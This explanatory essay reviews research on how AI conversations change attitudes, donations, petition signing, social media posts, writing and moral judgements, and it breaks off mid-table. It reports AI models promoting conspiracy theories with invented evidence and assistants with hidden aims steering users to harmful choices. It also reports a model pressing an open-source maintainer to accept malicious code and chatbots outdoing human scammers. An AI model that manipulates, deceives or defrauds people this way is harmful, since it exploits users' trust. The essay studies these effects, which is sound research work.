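The AI in the petition experiments seems to have changed attitudes mostly in some people and behavior mostly in others. Attitudes moved mostly among those who had rated the petition 5 or lower beforehand, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who had rated it 6 or 7. This is better evidence than the correlation between prompts because it shows which groups changed, and it is strong evidence against most of the extra signers being converts. But it doesn't track individuals within each group, so the supporters who signed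 could be the ones whose commitment had deepened.

The distinction affects which causes stand to gain from AI persuasion. Suppose a chat produces 25 extra signatures per 100 existing supporters and 8 per 100 other people, and raises attitudes by 0.05 SD among supporters and 0.25 SD among the others. Two causes each use it to reach 1,000 people.

| Invented numbers | Popular cause | Unpopular cause |
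|---|---|---|
| People who already support it | 700 | 200 |
| Average rise in attitude | 0.11 SD | 0.21 SD |
| Extra signatures | 199 | 114 |

Researchers who measured only attitudes would conclude that the chat does more for the unpopular cause, which has more people left to win over, but the popular cause would get nearly twice as many extra signatures. Some of the real petitions, such as the one on trees, had few obvious opponents, so an AI might not get as many signatures for a cause most people dislike.

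Why the supporters signed is less clear. The control group saw the same form, so the opportunity to sign doesn't explain the difference. But people in the other groups had also spent several minutes thinking about the subject, and an AI had tried to get them to sign. Two more comparison groups would help separate these influences. In one, the AI would discuss the subject evenly and ask for nothing. In the other, it would chat about recycling and then ask the person to sign. If the request alone produced 10 of the 19.7 points, about half of the effect would come from being asked.

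### Donations against professional canvassers

The first three studies in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compare an AI's effects on attitudes with those of human persuaders, including champion debaters. The fourth compares the AI with professional fundraisers and measures donations.

The researchers recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023, and used the same charity in the experiment. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers instructed the AI, Claude Opus 4.6, to explain what individual donations achieve. Participants did not know whether they were typing to a person or a machine. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to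 the charity.

| Compared with a control conversation | Extra donation per person | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 21.3p | 16.6p to 26.0p |
| Canvassers | 6.6p | 1.5p to 11.6p |

The AI's advantage was 14.7p. It came partly from the share of people who gave, which was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and partly from the size of their gifts, which were 12.9p larger among those who gave.

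This is strong evidence that an AI can get people to donate small sums, and it is better evidence than a rating would be that the conversation mattered to them. It is weaker evidence that AI is generally a better fundraiser than humans, because the human canvassers had to type, without copying and pasting, and couldn't use their voices or faces.

People's ratings of their conversation partner are weak evidence of why they donated. Participants scored the AI higher than the canvassers on all 14 questions about how their partner had tried to persuade them. The gap was widest on whether their partner had helped them plan how to act, although the AI's instructions were about the impact of donations. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest that the ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced.

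About four and a half months later, the researchers invited everyone back, gave them a new £1 and asked again how much they wanted to donate. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The gap between those two groups had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p, with an interval from −2.2p to 5.0p, so probably no more than about a third of the AI's advantage over the canvassers remained. The comparison with the control group is less certain because only 341 people had a control conversation. The original estimate had a margin of error of almost 5p, which would have grown to nearly 7p if half of each group came back, so the researchers could easily have missed a lasting effect of a few pence. They also hadn't preregistered the follow-up, meaning that they had not publicly committed to its analysis in advance.

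The first donations may have been mere compliance, since they stopped once the persuader had gone. But people can also sincerely decide to give once. Some may have felt that they had already done their share. Others may have forgotten what a pound can buy for a child, while still thinking well of the charity. In the paper's other studies, the AI's effect on attitudes also shrank a great deal over several months, though it remained detectable. The null result does show that one chat didn't turn people into noticeably more generous supporters of Save the Children.

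### Choices without attitudes and beliefs without posts

In an experiment on green shopping, behaviour again seemed to change more widely than attitudes. Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, assigned 576 Americans to talk about sustainability with one of four speaking avatars, to type to a chatbot, or to have no conversation. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. Before and after, participants chose between pairs of products on a screen.

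All four avatars led people to pick more sustainable products than the control group did. Only the whale significantly improved environmental attitudes. The text chatbot had access to the same facts as the avatars, but people who used it chose much the same products as people who had no conversation.

This is weak evidence that choices and attitudes are separate. With about 96 people in each condition, the other avatars could have changed attitudes by amounts too small to detect. The conversation also bore much more directly on the choice between products than on general attitudes to the environment, because the avatars could bring up the footprint of refill packs. Finally, the study was plainly about being green, and participants could choose the green option without having to buy it.

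*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite, in that beliefs changed a lot and stated behaviour changed much less. The paper is a revised version of the conspiracy research that left out a control conversation. In its fourth study, 1,272 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then wrote a social media post about it and said how likely they would be to share the post. Next they talked with one of four models, which was told to argue either for or against the theory and allowed to invent evidence. They then rated their belief again and wrote a new post.

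The researchers had five language models score the stance of each post. They counted a person as willing to spread the theory if the post supported the theory and the person rated their likelihood of sharing it above 50. GPT-5.2 usually refused to argue for the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14 points among people it was supposed to convince. The other three models mostly did as instructed.

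| After a model argued for the theory | Claude Opus 4.6 | Grok 4 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief, 0–100 scale | +23.2 | +20.9 | +16.1 |
| Change in share of people willing to spread it, percentage points | +8.8 | +8.5 | +4 |

Arguing against the theories changed beliefs by similar amounts, between 17 and 25 points with these three models, but it had a much larger effect on what people were willing to post. Across all four models, the share willing to spread the theory fell by 23.9 points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22.2 points.

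None of the three increases in the table is statistically significant by itself (p = .057, .061 and .66), but combining them gives a p-value of roughly .015. The models probably made people somewhat more willing to spread the theories, though by much less than we would expect from the change in belief.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are cautious about sharing claims that might be false, because doing so could damage their reputation. If so, someone who comes to think it 70% likely that the moon landing was faked might report that belief in a private rating but not in a public post that colleagues could read.

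They also argue that participants weren't just trying to please the researchers, since that would have affected beliefs and posts equally. But the effects needn't be equal. Moving a slider towards a conspiracy theory is an easy way to please the researchers, while writing a post in favour of one might look foolish to them. Wanting to look sensible would also produce the lopsided pattern, by discouraging posts for a conspiracy theory and encouraging posts against it. And since participants only said what they would share on an imaginary platform, the outcome is closer to an intention than to behaviour. The researchers had a good reason to use an imaginary platform, since they didn't want to spread conspiracy theories for real.

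The study also compares individuals, which the correlation between petition prompts does not. Among people whose model argued for the theory, those whose belief rose more also tended to shift further towards spreading it, with a correlation of .41. The correlation was .34 among people whose model argued against it. So belief and behaviour moved together from person to person, although arguing for and arguing against had very different effects on posts for the same change in belief. But even among people whose beliefs had not moved in the AI's direction, arguing against a theory changed posts more than arguing for it did. Some of them apparently became more careful about what they would say in public without becoming less convinced.

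### When an action is compliance

People can act just to comply, as they can when they answer a question. A man who doesn't care about trees might sign the Woodland Trust's petition because an AI has been patient with him for ten minutes and he would feel rude refusing. Or he might think signing is part of the task he is paid for. In either case, his signature is worth as much to the Woodland Trust as anyone else's, but it is no evidence that he changed his mind.

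One of the petition strategies is designed to create this kind of pressure. The model leads someone to make an explicit pledge, after which refusing to sign would be inconsistent. The person may then sign out of real commitment or just to avoid going back on their word.

Fraud can change what people do without changing their values. *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds* (Prada, 2026) reports on a simulation of "pig butchering", a scam in which the fraudster builds a relationship with the victim before asking for money. People trusted the chatbot more than the human scammers and were more likely to do what it asked. The victim of such a scam forms a false belief about who they are dealing with, but doesn't need to change their opinion on any wider subject.

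The harm can also depend entirely on what the person does. The UK AI Security Institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes an incident during a cybersecurity test in which a model tried to talk the maintainer of an open-source project into accepting malicious code. If a maintainer accepts such code, the people who install the software face the same risk whether he was convinced or only tired of arguing. Researchers measuring how dangerous a model is should therefore include cases where people comply without being convinced, while those measuring changes in belief need a way to exclude them.

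### Cost, privacy and delay

A simple model shows what makes an action informative. Suppose a person acts when

b + s > c,

where *b* is what the action is worth to them for its own sake, *s* is what it is worth to them to please whoever is asking, and *c* is what it costs. Let *s* be 50p after a persuasive chat and zero after a control conversation.

If signing is free, everyone who values signing (*b*) at more than −50p will sign after the persuasive chat, including people who slightly dislike the petition. If the action is donating £5, only people who value giving at more than £4.50 will donate. A large enough cost therefore ensures that everyone who acts cares about the cause to some degree.

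A costly action, such as a donation, is good evidence of how much people care about a cause, but much weaker evidence that the AI made them care more. Suppose the donation costs £5 and the persuasive chat creates pressure to give that is worth 50p. People who value the donation at between £4.50 and £5 will then give after the persuasive chat but not after the control one, even if they care no more than before. The whole treatment effect could consist of such people.

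The actions in these experiments were all fairly cheap.

| Action | What it cost | Who could see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a real petition | A name and email address | The petition's organisers and the researchers | Straight after the chat |
| Giving to Save the Children | Up to £1, about five minutes' pay | The researchers | Straight after, and 4.5 months later |
| Writing a mock post | A little effort | The researchers, and an imagined public | Straight after the chat |
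| Choosing products on a screen | Nothing | The researchers | Straight after, and two months later |

*Privacy* affects *s* directly, because people have less reason to please someone who will never find out what they did. Researchers could give each group its own link to the petition, tell participants that nobody can trace individual signatures, and count only the total for each link. They would then compare the chat's effect on signing when signatures are private with its effect when they are visible.

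| Invented signing rates | Persuasive chat | Control chat | Effect of the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers can see who signs | 40% | 21% | 19 points |
| Researchers see only group totals | 31% | 19% | 12 points |

Here 7 of the 19 points depend on people being watched. But this design prevents researchers from checking whether the people who signed were the ones whose ratings had changed.

An audience can also discourage people from acting, as the conspiracy posts suggest. Public exposure then adds to *c*, and people may not act on a belief they hold. If a chat has a larger effect on private actions than on public ones, reputation is the likely reason. Both are valid measures of behaviour, but an anonymous donation is a better guide to what someone believes, and a public post better predicts what other people will read.

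*Delay* also weakens the pressure, since the AI is no longer there and refusing it no longer feels rude. The second donation to Save the Children used delay in this way, but it required asking people twice, so a lasting change could have been missed if some felt they had already given enough. Researchers can avoid this by giving a random half of participants the donation form right after the chat and the other half the form a week later, so that nobody decides twice. A smaller effect a week later could mean either that the pressure had gone or that people had forgotten the arguments. To find out which, researchers could send some of the delayed group a short reminder of the facts, without a request from the AI. If the reminder brings donations back up, forgetting is the better explanation.

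## When behaviour changes first: writing with AI and following its advice

What people do can also change what they think. Suppose a woman with mixed feelings about social media writes a post about it with an autocomplete tool that keeps suggesting sentences about its harms. She accepts a few, and her post comes out critical. In a survey afterwards, she gives a more critical opinion than she would have before writing the post. Her opinion may have changed to match what she wrote.

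### Dissonance and self-perception

Psychologists have two classic explanations for this. The first is *cognitive dissonance*, which Festinger proposed in 1957. People feel uncomfortable when something they have done conflicts with something they think. Because they can't undo the act, they often change their opinion. In a 1959 experiment, Festinger and James Carlsmith had students do a very dull task, then paid them either $1 or $20 to tell the next person it was fun. Students who got $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who got $20. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, while students who had lied for $1 could ease their discomfort by deciding the task hadn't been so bad.

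Daryl Bem's theory of *self-perception*, which he set out most fully in 1972, does not depend on discomfort. Bem argued that people often infer their own attitudes the same way they infer other people's, from behaviour. An observer who heard a student praise the task for $1 would guess that the student liked it, but if the student got $20, the observer would attribute the same praise to the money. According to Bem, the student draws the same conclusions about himself.

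Dissonance should have the most effect when people freely write something that contradicts a view they hold, while self-perception should matter most when they have no firm view. Self-perception can also work when the text goes only slightly further than they would have gone. Both theories predict less change when people have an obvious outside reason for what they did. Writers who attribute the text to the AI may have such a reason.

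### Opinionated writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made it favourable to social media for half of these writers and critical for the other half.

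Writers with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people with the favourable assistant said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Survey answers shifted by 0.22 SD with the favourable assistant and 0.19 SD with the critical one, while the opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5 SD. Judging the writers' opinions by their posts alone would therefore overestimate how much those opinions had changed.

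Text may be an even poorer guide to opinion when an AI writes all of it. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), researchers asked 1,501 UK adults to edit AI-written paragraphs until they reflected their own opinions. Participants changed the paragraphs only 23% of the time, and most edits were minor. Some may have left a paragraph alone because it already matched their opinion, and others because they were in a hurry.

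Demand effects probably don't explain the survey result in the social media experiment. Only about 14% of participants guessed that the study might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. Only 30% of those whose view the assistant opposed noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, as did 10% of those whose view it supported.

Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for opinions before the writing task, because stating an opinion might have committed people to it. Random assignment makes the comparison between groups fair, but it can't show whether the assistant won over opponents or strengthened supporters. Knowing which happened would help to tell dissonance from self-perception. The researchers asked people afterwards what they had thought before the task, but the assistant had affected those answers too.

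*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education, some of them with an assistant that favoured the tests. The opinions of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the opinions of those who wrote alone.

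Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. This result is probably stronger because the group was not random. In the earlier experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted nothing probably started out further from its position than average.

In the second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its position, while those who wrote alone did not. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither step reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," said Mor Naaman, who worked on both projects, in Scientific American's *AI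 autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

The failure of the warnings is hard to explain under either classic theory. Someone who knows that the assistant is biased has an outside explanation for what she wrote, so she has less need to justify it and less reason to infer her own views from it. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism, and mentioned a third possibility called *biased scanning*, in which writing about one side makes that side's arguments come to mind more easily. A warning does not remove those arguments from memory, so biased scanning fits the result better. But the classic theories could still explain it if writers regard the text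 as their own despite the warning.

### Choosing from someone else's list

There is some evidence that they do. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated assistant, then played back each session and asked them what they had been thinking.

Suggestions appeared when people paused, which was often when they were working out what to say next. One participant said, "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." If people agreed with a suggestion after considering it, they usually kept it, reworded it or added an example from their own lives. They felt in control because they could reject or change anything, but they could choose only among the ideas the assistant showed them. One person had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because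 they "weren't wrong".

Suppose a woman agrees with eight of ten common arguments for social media and eight of ten against it. As she writes a post on the subject, an AI assistant suggests five of the arguments against, and she accepts the four she agrees with. Her post contains four criticisms and no praise, and she believes all of it. If the assistant had suggested arguments in favour instead, she would have written four sentences of praise and believed those too.

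Nothing in either post contradicts her views, so she has little reason to feel dissonance. Self-perception and biased scanning explain the case more easily. She might read her post and conclude that she is a critic of social media, or the harms might be fresher in her mind when she takes the survey. In the second case, she may care about the same things as before.

Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 of the writing sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as cyberbullying, had about four times the odds of writing about it, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in words they typed themselves. These figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever the person had already written. Someone who started a sentence about cyberbullying was likely to see a suggestion about it.

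Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their posts to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, and those with the favourable assistant devoted more to keeping in touch with friends and family. Some writers pushed back. One participant who disliked the favourable suggestions argued against them, but was still writing about a subject the assistant had introduced.

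### Reading the same arguments without writing

People who use an opinionated assistant both read one-sided arguments and write one-sided text. Comparing them with people who write alone can't show whether the writing contributed to any change in their beliefs, since reading the arguments might have been enough.

Jakesch and colleagues doubted that new information fully explained their result, partly because people's posts leaned towards the assistant's view from the first sentence, whereas arguments should persuade gradually. This is weak evidence. The assistant offered suggestions from the first time a writer paused, so the opening sentences could have been one-sided before anyone's opinion had changed.

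Williams-Ceci and colleagues made a better comparison in their first experiment, where a third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. This group's opinions moved less than those of people who used autocomplete. The result also counts against demand effects as the explanation, because a list of arguments for one side makes it more obvious what the researchers want than a suggestion in the middle of a sentence does.

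However, the people who read the list also wrote an essay, so the comparison doesn't show that writing is necessary. It shows that arguments have more effect when people see them while writing than when they see them beforehand. People may have skimmed the list, whereas suggestions at the cursor are hard to ignore. In the sessions that Bhat and colleagues analysed, suggestions were on the screen for nearly two of the about four minutes that people spent on the essay.

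To test whether writing matters, researchers would need a group that reads the arguments but writes nothing. Each person in it could watch a replay of the suggestions that one of the writers saw, in the same order and for the same length of time. Researchers would also need a group that neither reads the arguments nor writes.

| Invented average ratings, 1–5 | Writes a post | Writes nothing |
|---|---|---|
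| Sees the assistant's arguments | 3.45 | 3.20 |
| Sees no arguments | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Here, the arguments raise ratings by 0.20 among people who only read them and by 0.45 among people who also write, so writing adds 0.25 to their effect. If the two effects were equal, the assistant's unusually good position for presenting arguments would explain its influence, and neither classic theory would be needed.

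### Following personal advice

People also act on advice from chatbots. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial of this with 2,302 UK adults. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, while a control group talked with it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants answered a second survey.

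Among people who had discussed a personal matter, 75.6% said they had followed the AI's advice. The hobby group also received suggestions from the chatbot, and 59.5% said they had followed them. When the AI had personal information about the user, 77.7% said they had followed its advice, compared with 73.6% when it did not. Even when a language model rated the advice as high-stakes, more than 60% said they had followed it.

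The 75.6% figure is the share of people who reported following the AI's advice. Some of them would have done the same thing anyway, so the figure doesn't show how many people changed their behaviour because of the AI. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with back pain to walk more, and 75 later say that they did. If 55 of 100 similar people walked more without the advice, the advice changed the behaviour of about 20 people in 100. Subtracting the hobby group's 59.5% doesn't give the AI's effect, because that group received different advice. People were more likely to follow advice that they had found surprising, so the chatbot may have done more than endorse existing plans.

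The advice did not make people happier than a chat about hobbies did. Immediately afterwards, those who had discussed a personal matter scored 0.09 lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of wellbeing. By the second survey the difference was 0.02, too small to distinguish from zero. People who said they had followed the advice reported larger gains in wellbeing than those who hadn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

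A person can follow advice without changing what they value. A man who takes up swimming because a chatbot said it would help his back may have a new belief about swimming, or may just trust the chatbot's advice. If trust is the reason, he would probably have taken up cycling if the chatbot had recommended that instead.

Trust seems to grow with use. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. They rated it as more competent with each session and became more willing to take its advice. This fits the idea that people follow advice from a source they have come to trust, but doesn't show that one caused the other. After the first session, people whose chatbot was instructed to personalise its answers were less willing to take its advice than people with an ordinary one. Personalisation had the opposite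 effect in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, where participants reported weeks later what they had done.

High trust doesn't always lead to different decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) entered people in a real lottery for £97 and asked how much they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers would carry out the winner's decision. Some participants first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant and some with nobody. The sample was 572 people, including the human advisers.

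| Adviser | Average donation |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | £25.80 |
| Another person | £28.30 |
| Nobody | £30.40 |

People found the AI more trustworthy than the human advisers, by 0.92 SD, and its advice more convincing, but none of the differences in donations was statistically significant. The AI could still have made people noticeably less generous, because a rough 95% confidence interval for its effect on donations, compared with no adviser, runs from £10 less to £1 more.

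The advice may explain why trust made so little difference. When the researchers asked the model for its decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation, it adapted to the user, and the amounts it named averaged £36.70, almost the same as the £35.90 that human advisers suggested. Trust in an adviser can't change a decision much if the adviser mostly recommends what the person was already inclined to do. A better test of trust would have human and AI advisers recommend the same amount, far from what the person first had in mind.

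### When a choice only reveals a preference

Dissonance research has also relied on a simpler experiment from 1956, in which Jack Brehm had people rate household products, choose one of two to keep, and rate them again. The chosen product's rating rose and the rejected one's fell, a pattern called the *spreading of alternatives*. Psychologists took it as evidence that choosing something makes people like it more.

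Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in 2010 that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change, because ratings are imprecise and a choice gives extra information about what the person preferred all along.

Suppose 400 people are deciding between two holidays. Each person's true liking is 6 out of 7 for one and 4 for the other, and it never changes. But every rating is one point too high or too low, with equal probability, so the preferred holiday gets a 7 or a 5 and the other gets a 5 or a 3. On average, 100 of the 400 people will rate both holidays 5. An AI travel assistant talks to these 100, who seem undecided, and each then picks the holiday they truly prefer. Later they rate both again.

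| Average ratings of the 100 people | First rating | Second rating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday they chose | 5 | 6 | +1 |
| Holiday they rejected | 5 | 4 | −1 |

The gap between the two holidays has grown from zero to two points because these 100 people already had a preference, which their first ratings happened not to show and their choices then revealed. The larger gap could be mistaken for evidence that choosing, or the assistant, had changed what people wanted.

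Researchers can correct for this with a control group that rates everything twice before choosing. If they sort those ratings by what each person later chose, the same two-point gap appears, although the choice can't have caused it. If the gap were 2.5 points among people who chose between the two ratings, only the extra 0.5 would be evidence of a real change. Chen and Risen ran an experiment of this kind and found spreading even when both ratings came before the choice. Choosing may still have some effect on preferences. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites later research in which it did, mostly when the preferences had been weak or uncertain.

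Studies of writing assistants have a similar problem. Jakesch and colleagues note that the assistant's influence was strong among people who often accepted its suggestions, and take this as support for the idea that behaviour changed their opinions. But people who already agreed with the assistant accepted more of its suggestions, so they could have ended up close to its position without changing their views. Researchers could avoid this problem by letting a random half of writers insert suggestions with a keystroke while the other half can only read them. They would then compare everyone in the two groups, including people who never accept a suggestion.

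## Separating changed preferences from changed information

A man who has always kept his savings in a safe fund talks with an AI and moves them to a risky one. He may now expect the risky fund to do better, or he may mind risk less than he did. Only the second is a change of preference. The difference shows when he gets better information. If the AI misled him about the odds, he should move back once he learns the facts, but he won't if he now minds risk less.

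### Belief and preference in one formula

Economists describe choices like this with *expected utility*. The expected utility of an option *a* is

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here p(o | a) is how likely the person thinks outcome *o* is if they choose *a*, and u(o) is how much they value that outcome. The Σ sums over all possible outcomes, and the person chooses the option with the highest total.

In an expected-utility sum, the probabilities p represent a person's beliefs and the utilities u represent their preferences. An AI changes p when it convinces a man that a fund has beaten the market for ten years, whether or not that is true. It changes u when it persuades him to care more about what he leaves his children than about his own retirement. Politeness changes neither, but it adds pleasing whoever is asking to the outcomes in the sum.

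An AI could change a person's choice by rewording the options, without teaching the person anything or altering what they value. Kanwal and Tran cite Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people like a medical treatment better when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, even though both descriptions give the same odds of the same outcomes.

The everyday word "preference" blurs the distinction between what people want and what they believe. Kanwal and Tran separate immediate wants, goals that serve as means to something else, commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. An investor's preference for one fund is a means to an end, so new facts can reverse it without changing what he wants the money for. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge that researchers often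 use the word for beliefs as well.

### Two reasons for the same switch

Suppose the safe fund pays 120 for certain and the risky one pays either 200 or 50. The man values each fund as its average payment minus *k* times its standard deviation, where *k* is how much he dislikes risk. This rule is simpler than the full formula, but it still treats the odds as a belief and *k* as a preference.

At even odds, the risky fund has an average of 125 and a standard deviation of 75. If *k* is 0.1, it is worth 125 − 0.1 × 75 = 117.5 to him, so he stays with the safe fund. If an AI convinces him that the chance of success is 60%, the average rises to 140 and the standard deviation falls to 150 × √(0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 73.5. The risky fund is then worth about 132.7 to him, so he switches. He also switches if the AI halves *k* but doesn't change his estimate of the odds. The last column shows what happens when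 he learns that the odds are even and chooses again.

| | Believed chance of success | *k* | Value of the risky fund | Value after learning the true odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | 50% | 0.1 | 117.5 (stays safe) | 117.5 (stays safe) |
| AI raises the believed chance | 60% | 0.1 | 132.7 (switches) | 117.5 (switches back) |
| AI lowers his dislike of risk | 50% | 0.05 | 121.25 (switches) | 121.25 (keeps the risky fund) |
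| AI does both | 60% | 0.05 | 136.3 (switches) | 121.25 (keeps the risky fund) |

Neither change has to be this large. He would switch if he thought the chance of success was 52%, or if *k* fell below 0.067.

In the last row, most of the AI's effect came through the false odds, but a second choice between the funds would not show this. The man keeps the risky fund, as if only his preferences had changed. Researchers can separate the two effects by asking for the smallest certain payment he would accept instead of the risky fund. That amount rises from 117.5 to 136.3 after the chat and falls to 121.25 once he knows the true odds. Of the increase of about 19, about 15 came from belief and about 4 from preference.

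The test works only if he believes the correction. If he trusts the AI more than the researchers and settles on a 55% chance, the risky fund is worth 125 to him even with the original *k*, so he keeps it and his preferences seem to have changed when they haven't. Researchers therefore need to ask for his estimate again after giving him the facts. They should also give the facts to a control group, because people who never talked with the AI may be wrong about the odds too. Choosing the risky fund may itself have made him like it a little more.

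To separate changed preferences from changed information, researchers need to ask people what they believe, because choices alone reveal too little. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton et al., 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can infer both what a person wants and how rational they are from their behaviour without further assumptions.

### Assistants with hidden incentives

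In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases or emotional problems such as conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant, and rated them again. The researchers randomly assigned them to a neutral assistant, one with a hidden aim of promoting a harmful option, or one with both that aim and a list of psychological tactics.

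| Share of decisions | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: switched to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: switched to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: switched to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: switched to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the first row, 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the one with a hidden aim. The effect is large with either set of figures, at least for choices with nothing at stake.

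Sabour and colleagues describe the results as shifts in preference, but changes in what people believed about the products could explain most of the effect on purchases. The harmful options included products that did not exist, that did more than the buyer needed, or that would make the buyer dependent on them. Someone who picks a product that doesn't exist is presumably mistaken about the product and still wants what they wanted before. The assistant given tactics made things up in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and diverted attention from the better option in 23.1%. A single false claim can be enough to change what the buyer believes for the rest of the conversation.

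The emotional problems are harder to classify. The harmful options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame. A participant who moved towards venting may have come to believe that it would help, or may have put more weight on feeling better immediately. The assistant used pleasant feelings to persuade in 45.8% of its replies on these problems, compared with 29.8% on purchases, and this tactic could change either beliefs or preferences.

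When the study ended, the researchers told everyone which options were best. Asking people to choose again then would directly test whether the assistant had changed their preferences or only their information. People the assistant had only misinformed would switch back, although some might switch just to agree with the researchers.

### Chatbots and moral judgement

Moral dilemmas are a better place to look for a change in values, because the description of each dilemma includes what will happen. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 dilemmas. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of two chatbots built on GPT-4o, then judged it again. One chatbot reasoned from moral rules that nobody may break (*deontology*), and the other from whatever does the most good overall (*utilitarianism*). Two weeks after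 that, participants judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

The researchers scored utilitarian and deontological inclinations separately, using a method called *process dissociation*. It compares dilemmas in which a harmful act leads to the best overall result with dilemmas in which it doesn't. In the standard version, the utilitarian score U is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when harm doesn't lead to the best result, minus the share they reject when it does. The deontological score D is the share they reject when harm does lead to the best result, divided by 1 − U. Someone who rejects 90% of harmful acts that don't lead to the best result and 50% of those that do has U = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and D = 0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

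Each chatbot raised the score for its own principle and did not significantly change the other score. Immediately after the discussions, the two groups differed by 0.90 SD on the deontological score and 0.98 SD on the utilitarian one. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73 SD. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, but the deontological gap shrank by about 40%. With about 60 people in each group, a rough 95% confidence interval for the deontological gap at two weeks runs from 0.17 to 0.89 SD. The study had no group without a chatbot, but answering the questions again can't by itself explain why the two groups moved in different directions.

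Information could still play a part, because people don't always believe the outcomes stated in a dilemma. A reader may doubt that sacrificing one person would save five. If the utilitarian chatbot made such outcomes seem more certain, people would accept more harmful acts that lead to the best result, and U would rise while their values stayed the same.

The same explanation works less well for the rule-based chatbot. If the chatbot only made people doubt the promised outcomes, the person in the example might reject 70% of those acts instead of 50%. U would then fall by half, from 0.4 to 0.2, while D would rise only slightly, from 0.83 to 0.88. Lyu and colleagues instead found a clear rise in D and no significant change in U. This is some of the best evidence that a chatbot can change what people value, though participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time and may have remembered what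 the chatbot said about each one.

Someone who thinks there are moral truths could say that these participants had changed a belief about right and wrong, while someone who doesn't would say that they had come to care about different things. Either way, researchers have no true odds to show the participants.

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study of 53 people recruited through the University of Hong Kong, 47 of whom came back two weeks later. Participants rated how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, on a scale from 1 to 9. They then discussed four of the acts with a persuasive chatbot and, for four others, had unrelated conversations with another chatbot. The persuasive chatbot argued for a more lenient view if the participant's first rating was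 above 5 and a stricter one if it was below 5.

| Average immorality rating | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
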